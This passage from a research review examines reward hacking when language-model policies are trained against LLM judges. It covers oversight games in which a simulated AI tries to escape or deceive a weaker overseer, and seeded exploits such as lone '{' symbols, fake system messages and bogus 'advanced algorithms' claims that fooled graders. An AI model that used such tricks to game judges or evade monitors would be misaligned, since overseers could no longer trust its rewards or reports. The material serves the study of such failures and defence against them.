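| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret Mafia member | Rises | Rises less steeply |
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | Rises | Flat |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer | Rises | Mostly flat |

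If the gap in general skill determined the result, the two slopes in each game would be equal, but they differ in all four games. Suppose the Guard's rating in a game rises one point for each point of general rating, while the Houdini's rating in the game stays flat. Suppose also that a Guard with a general rating of 1,200 wins 50% of its games against a Houdini with a general rating of 1,300. If both models improve by 200 general points, the gap is still 100, but the Guard now wins 76% of the time. Debate and Wargames look roughly like this, so they fit the judge account better than the gap account.

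In Backdoor Code the attacker's skill mattered more, because a stronger Houdini more often produced a working backdoor. Once a backdoor worked, a stronger Houdini was no more likely to get it past the Guard.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on up to the target system. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 general points between the first overseer and the target, the predicted success rate was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

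Debate's figure is much higher than the others, but a judge that picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. All four figures are also extrapolations to a 400-point gap, since the 14 models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, a span of only 274 points.

### What the games leave out

In all of these games, the experimenters prompted models to deceive and kept the models' weights fixed. Engels and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning from human feedback or models fine-tuned to behave adversarially, which they leave to future work.

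Training can change a policy's rating as a Houdini while its general skill stays the same. The policy that learned to answer only "Thought process:" became very good at fooling one judge without becoming a better model. A rating against that judge from before training would not have reflected this skill. A rating from late in the run would, but only by counting the judge's errors, which the rating was supposed to predict.

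The gap in task skill also changes as the policy learns. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy started out less skilled than its judge and then overtook it. To estimate the later gap, a developer who knows only the initial one would have to predict how much the policy will learn.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang trained policies, varying both the policy and the judge. The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Both had first learned from 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions, and at the start they solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems, respectively. The eight judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Seven judged the smaller policy and five judged the larger one, giving 12 pairings with two to four runs each.

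Every run used GRPO with 64 rollouts per step, the same learning rate and no KL penalty, for 150 to 250 steps. The reward was based on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the judge's next token, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The judges gave their verdicts immediately, without writing any reasoning, so the findings might not hold for judges that check the sums in writing.

For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at step 0. Onset is again the point at which the fooled fraction h reaches 0.3 or 0.5. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150. Wang defines the capability gap as

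$$\text{gap}=\text{logit}(\text{judge's AUC})-\text{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy}),\qquad \text{logit}(x)=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

with both measured at step 0. A larger gap favours the judge. The two terms don't measure the same skill, since AUC is about telling right answers from wrong ones and accuracy is about finding the right answer. Wang would have needed each judge's own accuracy on the problems to avoid this, but recorded it for only two judges.

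The table orders the pairings by size ratio, which is the judge's parameter count divided by the policy's. The onsets are geometric means from a statistical model that accounts for runs that ended before reaching the threshold.

| Judge | Policy | Size ratio | AUC | Onset, h = 0.3 | Onset, h = 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.39 | 0.702 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 1.0 | 0.677 | 17.0 | 21.0 | 0.97 |
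| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 2.0 | 0.808 | 22.5 | 37.0 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 2.1 | 0.697 | 34.4 | 45.5 | 0.80 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.5B | 3.0 | 0.759 | 12.9 | 19.0 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 3.1 | 0.740 | 14.0 | 19.4 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 4.9 | 0.873 | 44.8 | 89.9 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 6.3 | 0.844 | 17.4 | 25.8 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 6.6 | 0.762 | 18.7 | 39.0 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 14.9 | 0.829 | 17.2 | 24.7 | 0.85 |
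| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 15.5 | 0.885 | 49.4 | 192 | 0.37 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 16.4 | 0.842 | 23.0 | 43.7 | 0.67 |

No pairing improved average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 0.04 at any point. Training with the answer key had detectably improved only the larger policy (the smaller one gained 0.022, interval −0.015 to 0.059), so only the larger policy's lack of progress can be attributed to the judge.

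The answers sampled during training improved at first. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of correct rollouts from the larger policy rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Wang traced most of this rise to sharpening, in which random samples come to resemble the answer to which the policy already assigned the highest probability. Training with the answer key produced the same early rise. In 33 of the 42 runs with a judge, h had reached 0.3 before the rollouts' accuracy peaked, so Wang's onset usually comes before rewards stop helping.

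### Larger gaps, earlier exploitation

Before running the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang chose two comparisons for which the gap account and the judge account lead to different predictions. The first comparison pairs the smaller policy with that judge, a gap of 2.40, and the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, a gap of 1.49. The size ratio is also larger in the first pairing, at 6.3 versus 4.9. If the gap determined how long a pairing holds out, the first pairing should hold out at least as long as the second.

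The smaller policy reached the 0.3 threshold for fooling its judge 2.6 times sooner than the larger policy, and the 0.5 threshold 3.5 times sooner. It had also moved less far from its starting point when it reached the 0.3 threshold, with a KL divergence of 5.0 to 7.3 nats, against 13.5 to 15.8 for the larger policy. However, only two of the larger policy's four runs have a comparable KL measurement. The plateau was 0.40 higher in the pairing that the gap account rates as safer.

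The second comparison came out the same way. The smaller policy with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a gap of 1.76, and the larger policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a gap of 0.99. Onset came 1.6 times sooner for the smaller pair at the 0.3 threshold and 1.9 times sooner at the 0.5 threshold.

Wang planned only the comparisons at the 0.5 threshold in advance, and intended them as descriptions rather than formal tests. Both paired the better judge with the better policy. The results therefore show that the difference between judges outweighed the difference between policies, which contradicts b = c but is consistent with a smaller effect of policy skill.

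A more direct check is to compare the two policies against the same judge, which is possible for four judges. If the gap account is right, the more skilled policy should fool each judge sooner. Measured by the 0.3 threshold, the larger policy instead took longer with three of the four (17.0 steps versus 14.0, 22.5 versus 17.4, and 34.4 versus 18.7). It was slightly faster with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge (44.8 versus 49.4), but that difference is well within the noise.

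Some of this could be an artefact of counting steps, because a larger policy may move less per step at the same learning rate. The comparison could also be biased in the opposite direction, because the larger policy solves the easy problems, so its wrong answers come from harder ones, where the judge might be easier to fool. Wang checked this second possibility on 324 problems that both policies got wrong in every initial sample, and the fooled fractions were close to those for all problems.

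### Correlations with AUC and with the gap

Wang calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, over all 12 pairings. A value of 1 means two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

| | With the judge's AUC | With the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Onset, h = 0.3 | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |
| Plateau | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) |

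AUC has the stronger correlation in both rows, but only its correlation with the plateau has an interval that excludes zero. The data don't settle whether AUC beats the gap. The difference between the two correlations is 0.36 for onset, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.91, and −0.38 for the plateau, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. These intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the pairings as independent when many share a judge or a policy.

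Adding more judges alone would do little to distinguish the two accounts. For any one policy, the gap is the logit of the judge's AUC minus a constant, so the gap and AUC rank that policy's judges identically. Only differences between policies can distinguish the accounts, and there are only two policies.

A judge's AUC also depends on whose answers it is scoring. All four shared judges had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers than on the smaller one's. For instance, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge's AUC fell from 0.740 to 0.677. If better policies make errors that are harder to spot, AUC already includes part of what the gap account says matters. A correlation with AUC is then better evidence that initial errors predict later ones than that the policy is irrelevant.

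AUC is also not a general measure of resistance. With the larger policy, the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge had almost the same AUC (0.697 and 0.702). Yet exploitation began at step 34 with the Llama judge, where the plateau was 0.80, and at step 18 with the Qwen3 judge, where the plateau was 0.98. Wang cites research by Huang and colleagues in which policies exploited the more accurate mathematics verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones. The result for AUC may therefore apply only to ordinary chat models prompted to judge.

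Wang looked for a better predictor of the plateau than AUC. Of eight candidate measures available at step 0, the best on the first eight pairings was the slope relating the judge's raw score to the chance that an answer is correct. Wang fixed this choice and the fitted prediction before training the smaller policy against three new judges. AUC put the three plateaus in the right order, while the slope got one pair wrong. The average error in the predicted plateau was 0.095 for AUC and 0.188 for the slope. Three judges are too few to choose between the two measures, but the result shows how a predictor that looks excellent on the data used to select it can do worse on new judges.

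The mistakes that judges accepted also don't look like a simple shortage of skill. If weaker judges failed because they couldn't do arithmetic, policies trained against them should have made more arithmetic errors. In samples of 40 accepted answers for each Qwen2.5 judge, the first error was arithmetic in 10 answers with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, 12 with the 3-billion one and 9 with the 7-billion one. More often, the solution set up the problem wrongly. Judges from different families also made partly different errors. Wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge barely fooled a Llama judge. A single number for skill can't represent such differences, which is why Lyu and colleagues try to predict individual exploits instead.

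### Testing the ratio of parameter counts

The simplest version of a capability ratio is the judge's parameter count divided by the policy's. Three of Wang's judges were about 15 to 16 times the size of the same policy:

| Judge | Size ratio | Onset, h = 0.3 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.5 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Llama 8B | 16.4 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 7B | 14.9 | 17 | 0.85 |

The ratio of judge size to policy size does not determine exploitation. These rows have nearly the same ratio, but onset differs by a factor of almost three, and the plateau varies from about a third of the possible range to most of it. Very different ratios can also give nearly the same onset. The OLMo judge, at 14.9 times the policy's size, lasted until step 17.2, while the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, facing a policy of its own size, lasted until step 17.0.

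The same test can cover all 12 pairings. The rank correlations below were calculated for this report from Wang's published figures. Onset at the 0.3 threshold has a correlation of 0.32 with the size ratio and 0.73 with the judge's size alone. (The second figure drops to 0.66 with the rounded sizes in the models' names, because more judges then tie.) The plateau has a correlation of −0.45 with the ratio and −0.81 with the judge's size. Dividing by the policy's size therefore makes the prediction worse.

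Separating the pairings by policy shows why. The ratio ranks onset well within each group, with a correlation of 0.86 across the smaller policy's seven pairings and 0.90 across the larger policy's five. But policy size is constant within a group, so the ratio varies only with the judge's size. Pooling the groups tests whether dividing by policy size helps. The larger policy has about three times as many parameters, so its ratios are about a third as large, but its onsets are not correspondingly earlier.

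These figures need the same caution as Wang's. The twelve pairings share eight judges and two policies, so they contain less information than twelve independent pairings would, and nothing here formally establishes that 0.73 is higher than 0.32. The correlation with judge size also depends on the choice of judges, since size would have explained almost nothing if Wang had used only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

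### What remains of the gap account

One of Wang's own tests favoured the gap account. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 0.5 threshold, the larger policy reached onset at about step 90 and the smaller one at about step 192. Under the rule Wang had written in advance, this counted as an effect of policy size under a strong judge. Wang did not adopt that conclusion, because the difference vanished at the 0.3 threshold and when measured in KL. The 0.5 threshold also lies just above that judge's plateau, and three of the smaller policy's four runs never reached it. The decision is reasonable, but Wang made it after seeing the results.

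The more serious limitation is that the judge was at least as large as the policy in 11 of the 12 pairings, whereas Kenton and colleagues' warning concerns weaker judges. While the judge is more capable, its errors could determine how quickly the policy exploits it, and the capability gap could start to matter once the policy becomes the more capable of the two. Wang cites 2022 work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour, and concedes that testing two policy sizes can't rule out such a threshold.

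Wang's single pairing with a smaller judge doesn't supply the missing evidence on capability gaps. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge solved 58.5% of the problems and the policy 61%, so they were about equally skilled. This judge lasted about as long as the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge by the 0.3 threshold and, if anything, longer by the 0.5 threshold. But it came from a different model family and used a different prompt format, and the Qwen2.5 judge's plateau was already 0.97, which left almost no room for a worse result. Wang had first tried a smaller judge from the policy's own family but excluded it because its AUC of 0.581 was below the required minimum of 0.60. That minimum excluded nearly useless judges, although a gap effect should be easiest to see with them.

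Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues make the strongest claim for a capability gap in *RLLM*. They train policies with rewards from a language model that reasons before it scores, and conclude that this judge must be substantially more capable than the policy. They trained the main policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 mathematics problems without showing the judge reference answers. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions. "Trained" judges had learned to predict whether the policy's own answers were correct, using labels from GPT-OSS-120B.

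| Judge | Policy's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 43.4% |

Training raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy at recognizing correct answers from 70% to 81%, but the small judge's accuracy stayed at about 57%. The policy gained most from the better judge, and Whitehouse and colleagues attribute this to the gap in capability between judge and policy. With the policy fixed, however, a better judge always means a larger gap, so the judge's capability alone explains the result equally well.

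Other rows in the table count against a rule based on size. Two policies improved when they judged themselves, with no gap between policy and judge, although a gap may help. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy gained more from being prompted to judge itself than from a Llama judge almost five times as large. The 8-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.8% when it judged itself, and to 62.3% with the trained 32-billion-parameter judge.

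In one experiment the judge was much smaller than the policy. Qwen3-1.7B judged OctoThinker-8B, a Llama-based model that had not yet had this kind of training, and the policy's average on six benchmarks rose from 10.3% to 15.1%. With a scalar reward model of 8 billion parameters, it rose only to 13.5%. But the smaller model was probably better at mathematics, since it averaged 35.2% on the five competitions before training, compared with 1.9% for OctoThinker-8B. The outcome followed the difference in skill rather than the difference in size.

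Whitehouse and colleagues also hold size constant and change only the answers the judge learns from. When a 32-billion-parameter judge was trained on the policy's own answers, the policy reached 43.4%. When the same model was trained on other models' answers, the policy reached 41.1% with answers from a weaker Llama model and 40.4% with answers from a stronger Qwen model, both slightly below the 41.9% it reached without any judge training. All these judges would get about the same rating on a scale based on general capability.

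These experiments measure the policy's accuracy after training, not when exploitation begins. Accuracy can rise even as the policy learns to get some wrong answers past the judge. The results support the advice to use a capable judge, but they can't be used to determine a critical gap.

Few studies vary the policy enough to test the gap account. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter judge with a single 1.7-billion-parameter policy and acknowledges that much of the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak policy. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. In an unaccepted submission, Wang, Raychev and colleagues varied both the policy and the judge from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found that the judge's size mattered most, even when the judge was far larger than the policy. That favours the judge account, but the task was creative writing,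 which has no answer key.

Wang's study needs confirmation too. It is a single-author preprint, and Wang discloses that AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments, calculated the statistics and drafted the paper under his direction. He reports checking all the figures and reading the sampled answers. Each stage had a written specification before its runs, and the paper lists the deviations, which makes it easier to tell planned tests from later ones. An independent group could repeat the work with little compute, since all the runs took about 67 hours on a single A100 processor. Adding two or three larger policies from the same family, including some clearly better than their judges, would test whether c is really close to zero.

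## Comparing the two sides in rewarded errors

Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. A trick that would fool the judge every time does no harm while the policy never tries it, and neither does one that the judge always rejects. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates. If the policy generates N samples per training step, a share p of them consist of some exploit, and the judge accepts that exploit with probability FPR, then the exploit's exposure is

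$$E = N\,p\,\text{FPR}$$

This is the expected number of accepted exploits per step at the start of training.

Suppose the policy generates 256 samples per step, 2% of them are the exploit, and the judge accepts it 61% of the time. The policy then produces about 5.1 exploits per step, and the judge accepts about 3.1 of them. Lyu and colleagues fitted a relation between exposure and the step t at which exploitation began in their runs:

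$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03\log E$$

For an exposure of 3.1, this gives onset at about step 87. If a better judge accepts the same exploit only 30.5% of the time, exposure halves to 1.6 and the predicted onset moves to about step 178. Halving the policy's production rate would change the prediction by the same amount.

The slope would be close to −1 if exploitation began after a fixed number of accepted exploits. If onset takes c accepted exploits and they arrive at a rate of E per step, then t = c/E. The fit gives a c of about 281, but this assumes a constant rate, and accepted exploits become more frequent as training reinforces them. In the runs, the exploited patterns had between 234 and 804 accepted samples before onset.

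### Fourteen seeded exploits

Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with whole-number answers, and the judge compared each answer with a reference. They studied 14 types of junk answer, including lone symbols, gibberish, fake system messages, orders to the grader and openers such as "Thought process:". They used fresh random text for gibberish and one string chosen in advance for every other type, then measured how often each judge accepted each type.

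The policy hardly ever produced these junk strings by itself, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the strings. They made three versions of the starting policy, so that each type of string made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This design separates the two factors, which might be correlated in ordinary training, for instance if a judge accepts a format that the policy often uses.

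The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Four core judges each trained all three starting policies, once on hard problems and once on easy ones (24 runs). Three more judges, held back to test whether the findings carried over, trained the same policies on hard problems only (9 runs). The last 3 runs used a policy with no seeded junk. Ten additional runs tested predictions that Lyu and colleagues had recorded before training.

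### Which exploit came first

Exploitation began in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, in none of the 12 on easy problems and in none of the 3 unseeded runs. The table shows how well four scores, all available before training, identified the exploits.

| Score | Runs in which the first exploit scored highest | AUROC, 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
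| Production rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank exploits | 0.379 |

The AUROC here is the probability that a score ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, with all runs pooled. It is not the judge's AUC on correct and wrong answers. FPR alone does nearly as well as exposure by this measure (the difference is 0.037, interval 0.020 to 0.055), probably because many patterns had an FPR near zero and were easy to rule out. Identifying which of the remaining patterns was exploited first is harder. In 5 of the 12 runs, that pattern had neither the highest FPR nor the highest production rate.

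These 12 runs started from only three policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six of the further runs avoid this problem because each had its own starting policy. Lyu and colleagues seeded just two exploits in each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure pointed to one exploit and a single factor pointed to the other.

In 2.1% of samples from one of these runs, the policy claimed that its "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time. In 0.6% of samples, it offered an empty proof, which only asserts that some theorems establish the answer, and the judge accepted this 90% of the time. The algorithm claim had an exposure of 3.3, compared with 1.4 for the empty proof, and it took hold first. In another run, the policy produced the empty proof less often than the other exploit, but the empty proof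 had three times the FPR and took hold first. In all six runs, the exploit with the higher exposure took hold first.

### Predictions recorded before training

For each of the ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded the exploit they expected first and a 90% window for its onset, extending a factor of about 1.9 on either side of the predicted step. In all six two-exploit runs, onset fell inside the window but came early, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, so the fitted relation was biased in this setting. The number of accepted samples before onset was in the usual range (378 to 670), but they had accumulated at 2.1 to 3.4 times the starting exposure, against 1.2 to 2.6 times in the main runs. Perhaps an exploit spreads faster when it competes with one other seeded exploit instead of thirteen. The count of accepted exploits was more consistent between the two settings than the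 timing was, but only the timing helps a developer who has not yet started the run.

In the other four runs, a rule rejected one of the exploits to simulate a developer's patch. Exposure identified the first exploit in three of these runs, while FPR alone did so in none. Patching the exploit that had prevailed in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one case and 20 in the other, because another exploit took its place.

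Starting exposure also has something like a critical value, as no pattern that started below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs. Lyu and colleagues took this value from the core judges and applied it to the nine runs with held-back judges, where it correctly classified eight as having exploitation or not. The 300-step limit alone can't explain the critical value, since the fitted relation predicts onset at step 144 for an exposure of 1.92. The onset predicted at step 178 in the example above may therefore never occur.

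### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

Exposures as high as 9.4 produced no exploitation on easy problems. Of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in difficulty, 7 had exploitation only on the hard problems, and none had it only on the easy ones.

How much a policy gains from an exploit depends on how often its honest attempts are rewarded. The starting policy solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. Early in training, the judges that proved exploitable accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An exploit that the judge accepts 61% of the time is therefore rewarded much more often than honest work on hard problems, but no more often on easy ones.

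GRPO's arithmetic makes this exact. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer's advantage is √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). With the acceptance rates above, that comes to between 1.7 and 2.0 on hard problems and between 0.7 and 0.8 on easy ones. Each accepted exploit thus pushes the policy about 2.6 times as hard on the hard problems. Rejected exploits push the other way. An accepted answer scores 1 − q above the group's mean and a rejected one scores q below it, so averaged over both outcomes, an exploit's advantage is proportional to

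$$\text{FPR}(1-q)-(1-\text{FPR})\,q=\text{FPR}-q$$

Training therefore favours an exploit only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. At an FPR of 0.61, the difference is 0.40 when q is 0.21 and −0.03 when q is 0.64, so training would slightly discourage the exploit on easy problems.

This also changes the effect of improving the judge. Cutting the FPR from 0.61 to 0.305 halves exposure, but on hard problems, where q is 0.21, it cuts FPR − q by more than three quarters, from 0.40 to 0.095. The one wrong prediction among the patched runs fits this account. The predicted winner, a fake system message, had an FPR of 30% under a judge that accepted 26% of all the starting policy's answers, and its share stayed flat.

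Lyu and colleagues combined these ideas in a second score, p(FPR − q)/√(q(1 − q)), with q measured on the starting policy. On the core runs, its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure. The improvement came mostly because the second score ranked the frequent exploits on easy problems low. The analysis was secondary, and the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, but the score has no fitted parameters.

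A similar product appeared in separate experiments with deliberately faulty checkers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that the effect of a false positive tied to a behaviour depends mainly on how often the starting policy shows that behaviour and how well it aligns with the true reward. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy in those experiments fell in line with the behaviour's starting frequency times its advantage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The policy did not exploit a false positive that worked only half the time, because its advantage was too small.

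"Hard" here means hard for this policy. A more skilled policy solves more of the same problems, which raises q and leaves less to gain from an exploit. A stronger policy may therefore not always be more dangerous to a given judge, though it might also produce exploits that a weaker one never would.

### Takeovers after the first exploit

Exposure describes only the starting policy, and the policy changes as an exploit spreads. Suppose most answers in every group come to use the "advanced algorithms" claim, which has an FPR of 0.61. The group's acceptance rate q then rises towards 0.61. The claim no longer has any advantage over the average answer, and a fake system message accepted 30% of the time is now worse than average. But the empty proof, accepted 90% of the time, is better than average by 0.29, so training will spread it if the policy still produces it occasionally.

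This happened in one of the two-exploit runs, where the claim reached onset at step 50 and the empty proof at step 70. In a repeat with a different seed, the empty proof had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, and the claim remained the leading exploit to the end. In all six runs with a later takeover, the exploit that took over had the higher FPR. In the two-exploit runs, the exploits that took over had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, lower than that of any exploit that came first in the main runs.

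Starting exposure thus helps predict when exploitation begins, while the depth it reaches depends more on the highest FPR among the exploits the policy still produces. Wang found a similar pattern with quite different errors, where the judge's AUC tracked the final plateau more clearly than the onset.

### Why accuracy on ordinary answers misled

The developer usually checks a judge by measuring its accuracy on a labelled sample. In the core runs, this check did worse than chance (0.379). *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies a case that shows how that can happen.

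They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with a two-stage checker. A rule-based program compared each answer with the reference, and a language model reviewed the answers the program rejected. They first used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an open reasoning model, as the reviewer, and then a version they had fine-tuned for the job. On those rejected answers, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the reviewer recognized from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

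Training went worse with the better reviewer. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply and diverged from the assessment of GPT-4o, which served as the gold standard, and the policy was submitting single characters such as "{" or long gibberish. Even the best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 57.3% with the original reviewer and 55.0% with the program alone. Huang and colleagues saw no exploitation of the original reviewer.

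Huang and colleagues then tested both reviewers on 13 types of junk, with puzzling results. The original accepted lone symbols 23.6% of the time, modestly less than the fine-tuned version's 29.5%, but it accepted gibberish more often. They suggested that their policy was too weak to exploit the original's weaknesses.

Lyu and colleagues used the same two models as judges and offer the more specific explanation that a policy submits a particular string, not an average of all symbols. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on only 13%. When training started from identical policies, the fine-tuned judge was exploited in all three runs on hard problems. The original was exploited in one, the only run in which any of its exposures exceeded 1.92.

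The fine-tuned judge's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on correct and on wrong answers) was 0.979 on the policy's own responses, and the original judge's was 0.933. Neither figure depends much on how the judge handles "{", because it almost never occurs in those responses. All four core judges scored between 0.933 and 0.985, so their ranking depends on small differences, and a single score per judge can't indicate which of 14 exploits will win.

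*Rate or Fate?* (2026) recommends measuring J early in training. J is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is zero or negative, more training stalls or harms the policy, and if J is positive, errors mostly slow learning down. J is a useful guide when errors are random, but like accuracy, it describes the judge as a whole and can miss rare exploits. On hard problems, the policy exploited one judge every time, even though that judge's balanced accuracy of 0.979 gives a J of 0.958, close to perfect.

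Wang's AUC was more informative because the sample used to calculate it was already full of the fluent wrong solutions that training went on to amplify and that later fooled his judges. His judges also differed more, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.89. A test on ordinary answers can therefore be useful when exploits resemble those answers, but it misses exploits that are rare junk.

### Exposure as a common scale

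Exposure expresses both sides in one unit, accepted exploits per step. The policy produces Np exploits per step, and the judge accepts one in every 1/FPR of them on average, so exposure is Np divided by 1/FPR. Both quantities can be measured before training, and their ratio predicted the outcomes of new runs.

The judge's compute is not part of this ratio and matters only if it changes the FPR. One of the core judges, xVerify-0.5B, has half a billion parameters, a third as many as the policy. Its developers trained it to output a verdict directly, and it wrote at most 16 tokens per verdict. It accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and none of its six runs led to exploitation. The largest judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters and accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems. If a policy produced "{" in 4% of its samples, its exposure would be at most 0.04 with the small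 judge and 8.7 with the large one, so ranking the two judges by size would put them in the wrong order.

Small judges are not always safer than large ones. Lyu and colleagues also audited Qwen3.8-27B, another large model, which accepted no string on more than 1.5% of problems. They left it out of training because it offered too little to exploit. Among the judges that Huang and colleagues tested, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted junk 1.2% of the time on average, while a version of the same size specialized in mathematics accepted it 12.0% of the time. The general-purpose model had accepted two thirds of the junk in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which used other strings and a prompt that included the question. An FPR therefore applies only to a particular combination of judge, prompt and string.

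Extra verdicts may not change the FPR either. The judge that accepted the "advanced algorithms" claim 61% of the time always chose its most probable next token, so nine verdicts on one answer would normally be identical. Judging compute would rise ninefold while exposure stayed at 3.1.

The policy's side of the ratio also includes an untested term, the number of samples per step, N. Every run used 256, so nobody knows whether N belongs in the formula. Under the formula, doubling N would halve the number of steps to onset. But this training recipe averages over the batch, so the exploit would make up the same share of each update, and onset might come at about the same step, after twice as many accepted exploits. Until someone varies the batch size, the figure of 1.92 applies only to batches of 256.

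### Behaviours too rare to sample

Without seeding, Lyu and colleagues found only 19 junk answers, counting all 14 types, in 174,760 samples from the original policy. Even if a judge accepted every one, the combined exposure would be below 0.03 accepted exploits per step, about 70 times less than the lowest exposure that led to exploitation. Extrapolating the fitted relation to that exposure would put onset at about step 11,000. The extrapolation goes well beyond the data, but it is consistent with the unseeded runs, in which no exploitation occurred.

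Exploitation can begin without deliberate seeding, as it did around iteration 450 in Huang and colleagues' run with a larger policy. Ordinary fine-tuning data can also introduce cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that even a trace of it in the fine-tuning examples makes later exploitation much more likely in models that otherwise resist it. *Checking the Checkers* notes that 1.2% of the examples in those experiments contained cheating, and that two of six models began to exploit the reward within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The other four did so little or not at all, so the effect of a similar amount of cheating varies between models.

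Measuring p directly for a one-in-a-million behaviour would take many millions of samples. In 2026 EleutherAI, a research organization, tried a shortcut called importance sampling on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, using coding problems that each contained a loophole. The method starts the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, lets the model continue, and then corrects for how unlikely those words were. To get natural-sounding openings, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits with the reasoning removed and collected the reasoning that this copy then produced. If the copy writes a certain opening once in 100 attempts and the original model would write it once in a million, each exploit that follows counts as 0.0001 of an exploit.

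The estimated rates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 exploits per billion attempts, while direct sampling found about 3 per 10,000. Most early exploits contained no reasoning about cheating and looked like accidents, so openings that expressed an intent to cheat did not capture how exploits usually happened. An error this large would make any calculation of exposure useless.

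The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI measured how quickly they rose over the first few checkpoints and used this to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. The method ranked a type that did above one that didn't with probability 0.90 at the earliest cutoff and 1.00 at the next. However, there were only 16 cases, and the task was mostly to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, partly because it made the learning curve more predictable. EleutherAI's related post *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced less exploitation than expected, perhaps because Qwen3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one coding problem to another.

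Other early signals are at a similar stage. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* proposes tracking, as a candidate warning sign, a capability that grows inside the model before any exploitation is visible.

### Errors that are not a single trick

All 14 of Lyu and colleagues' exploits work on any problem. Once training has reinforced "{" on one question, the policy can use it on the next. But many false positives are tied to a single question, so high exposure to them needn't lead to a takeover.

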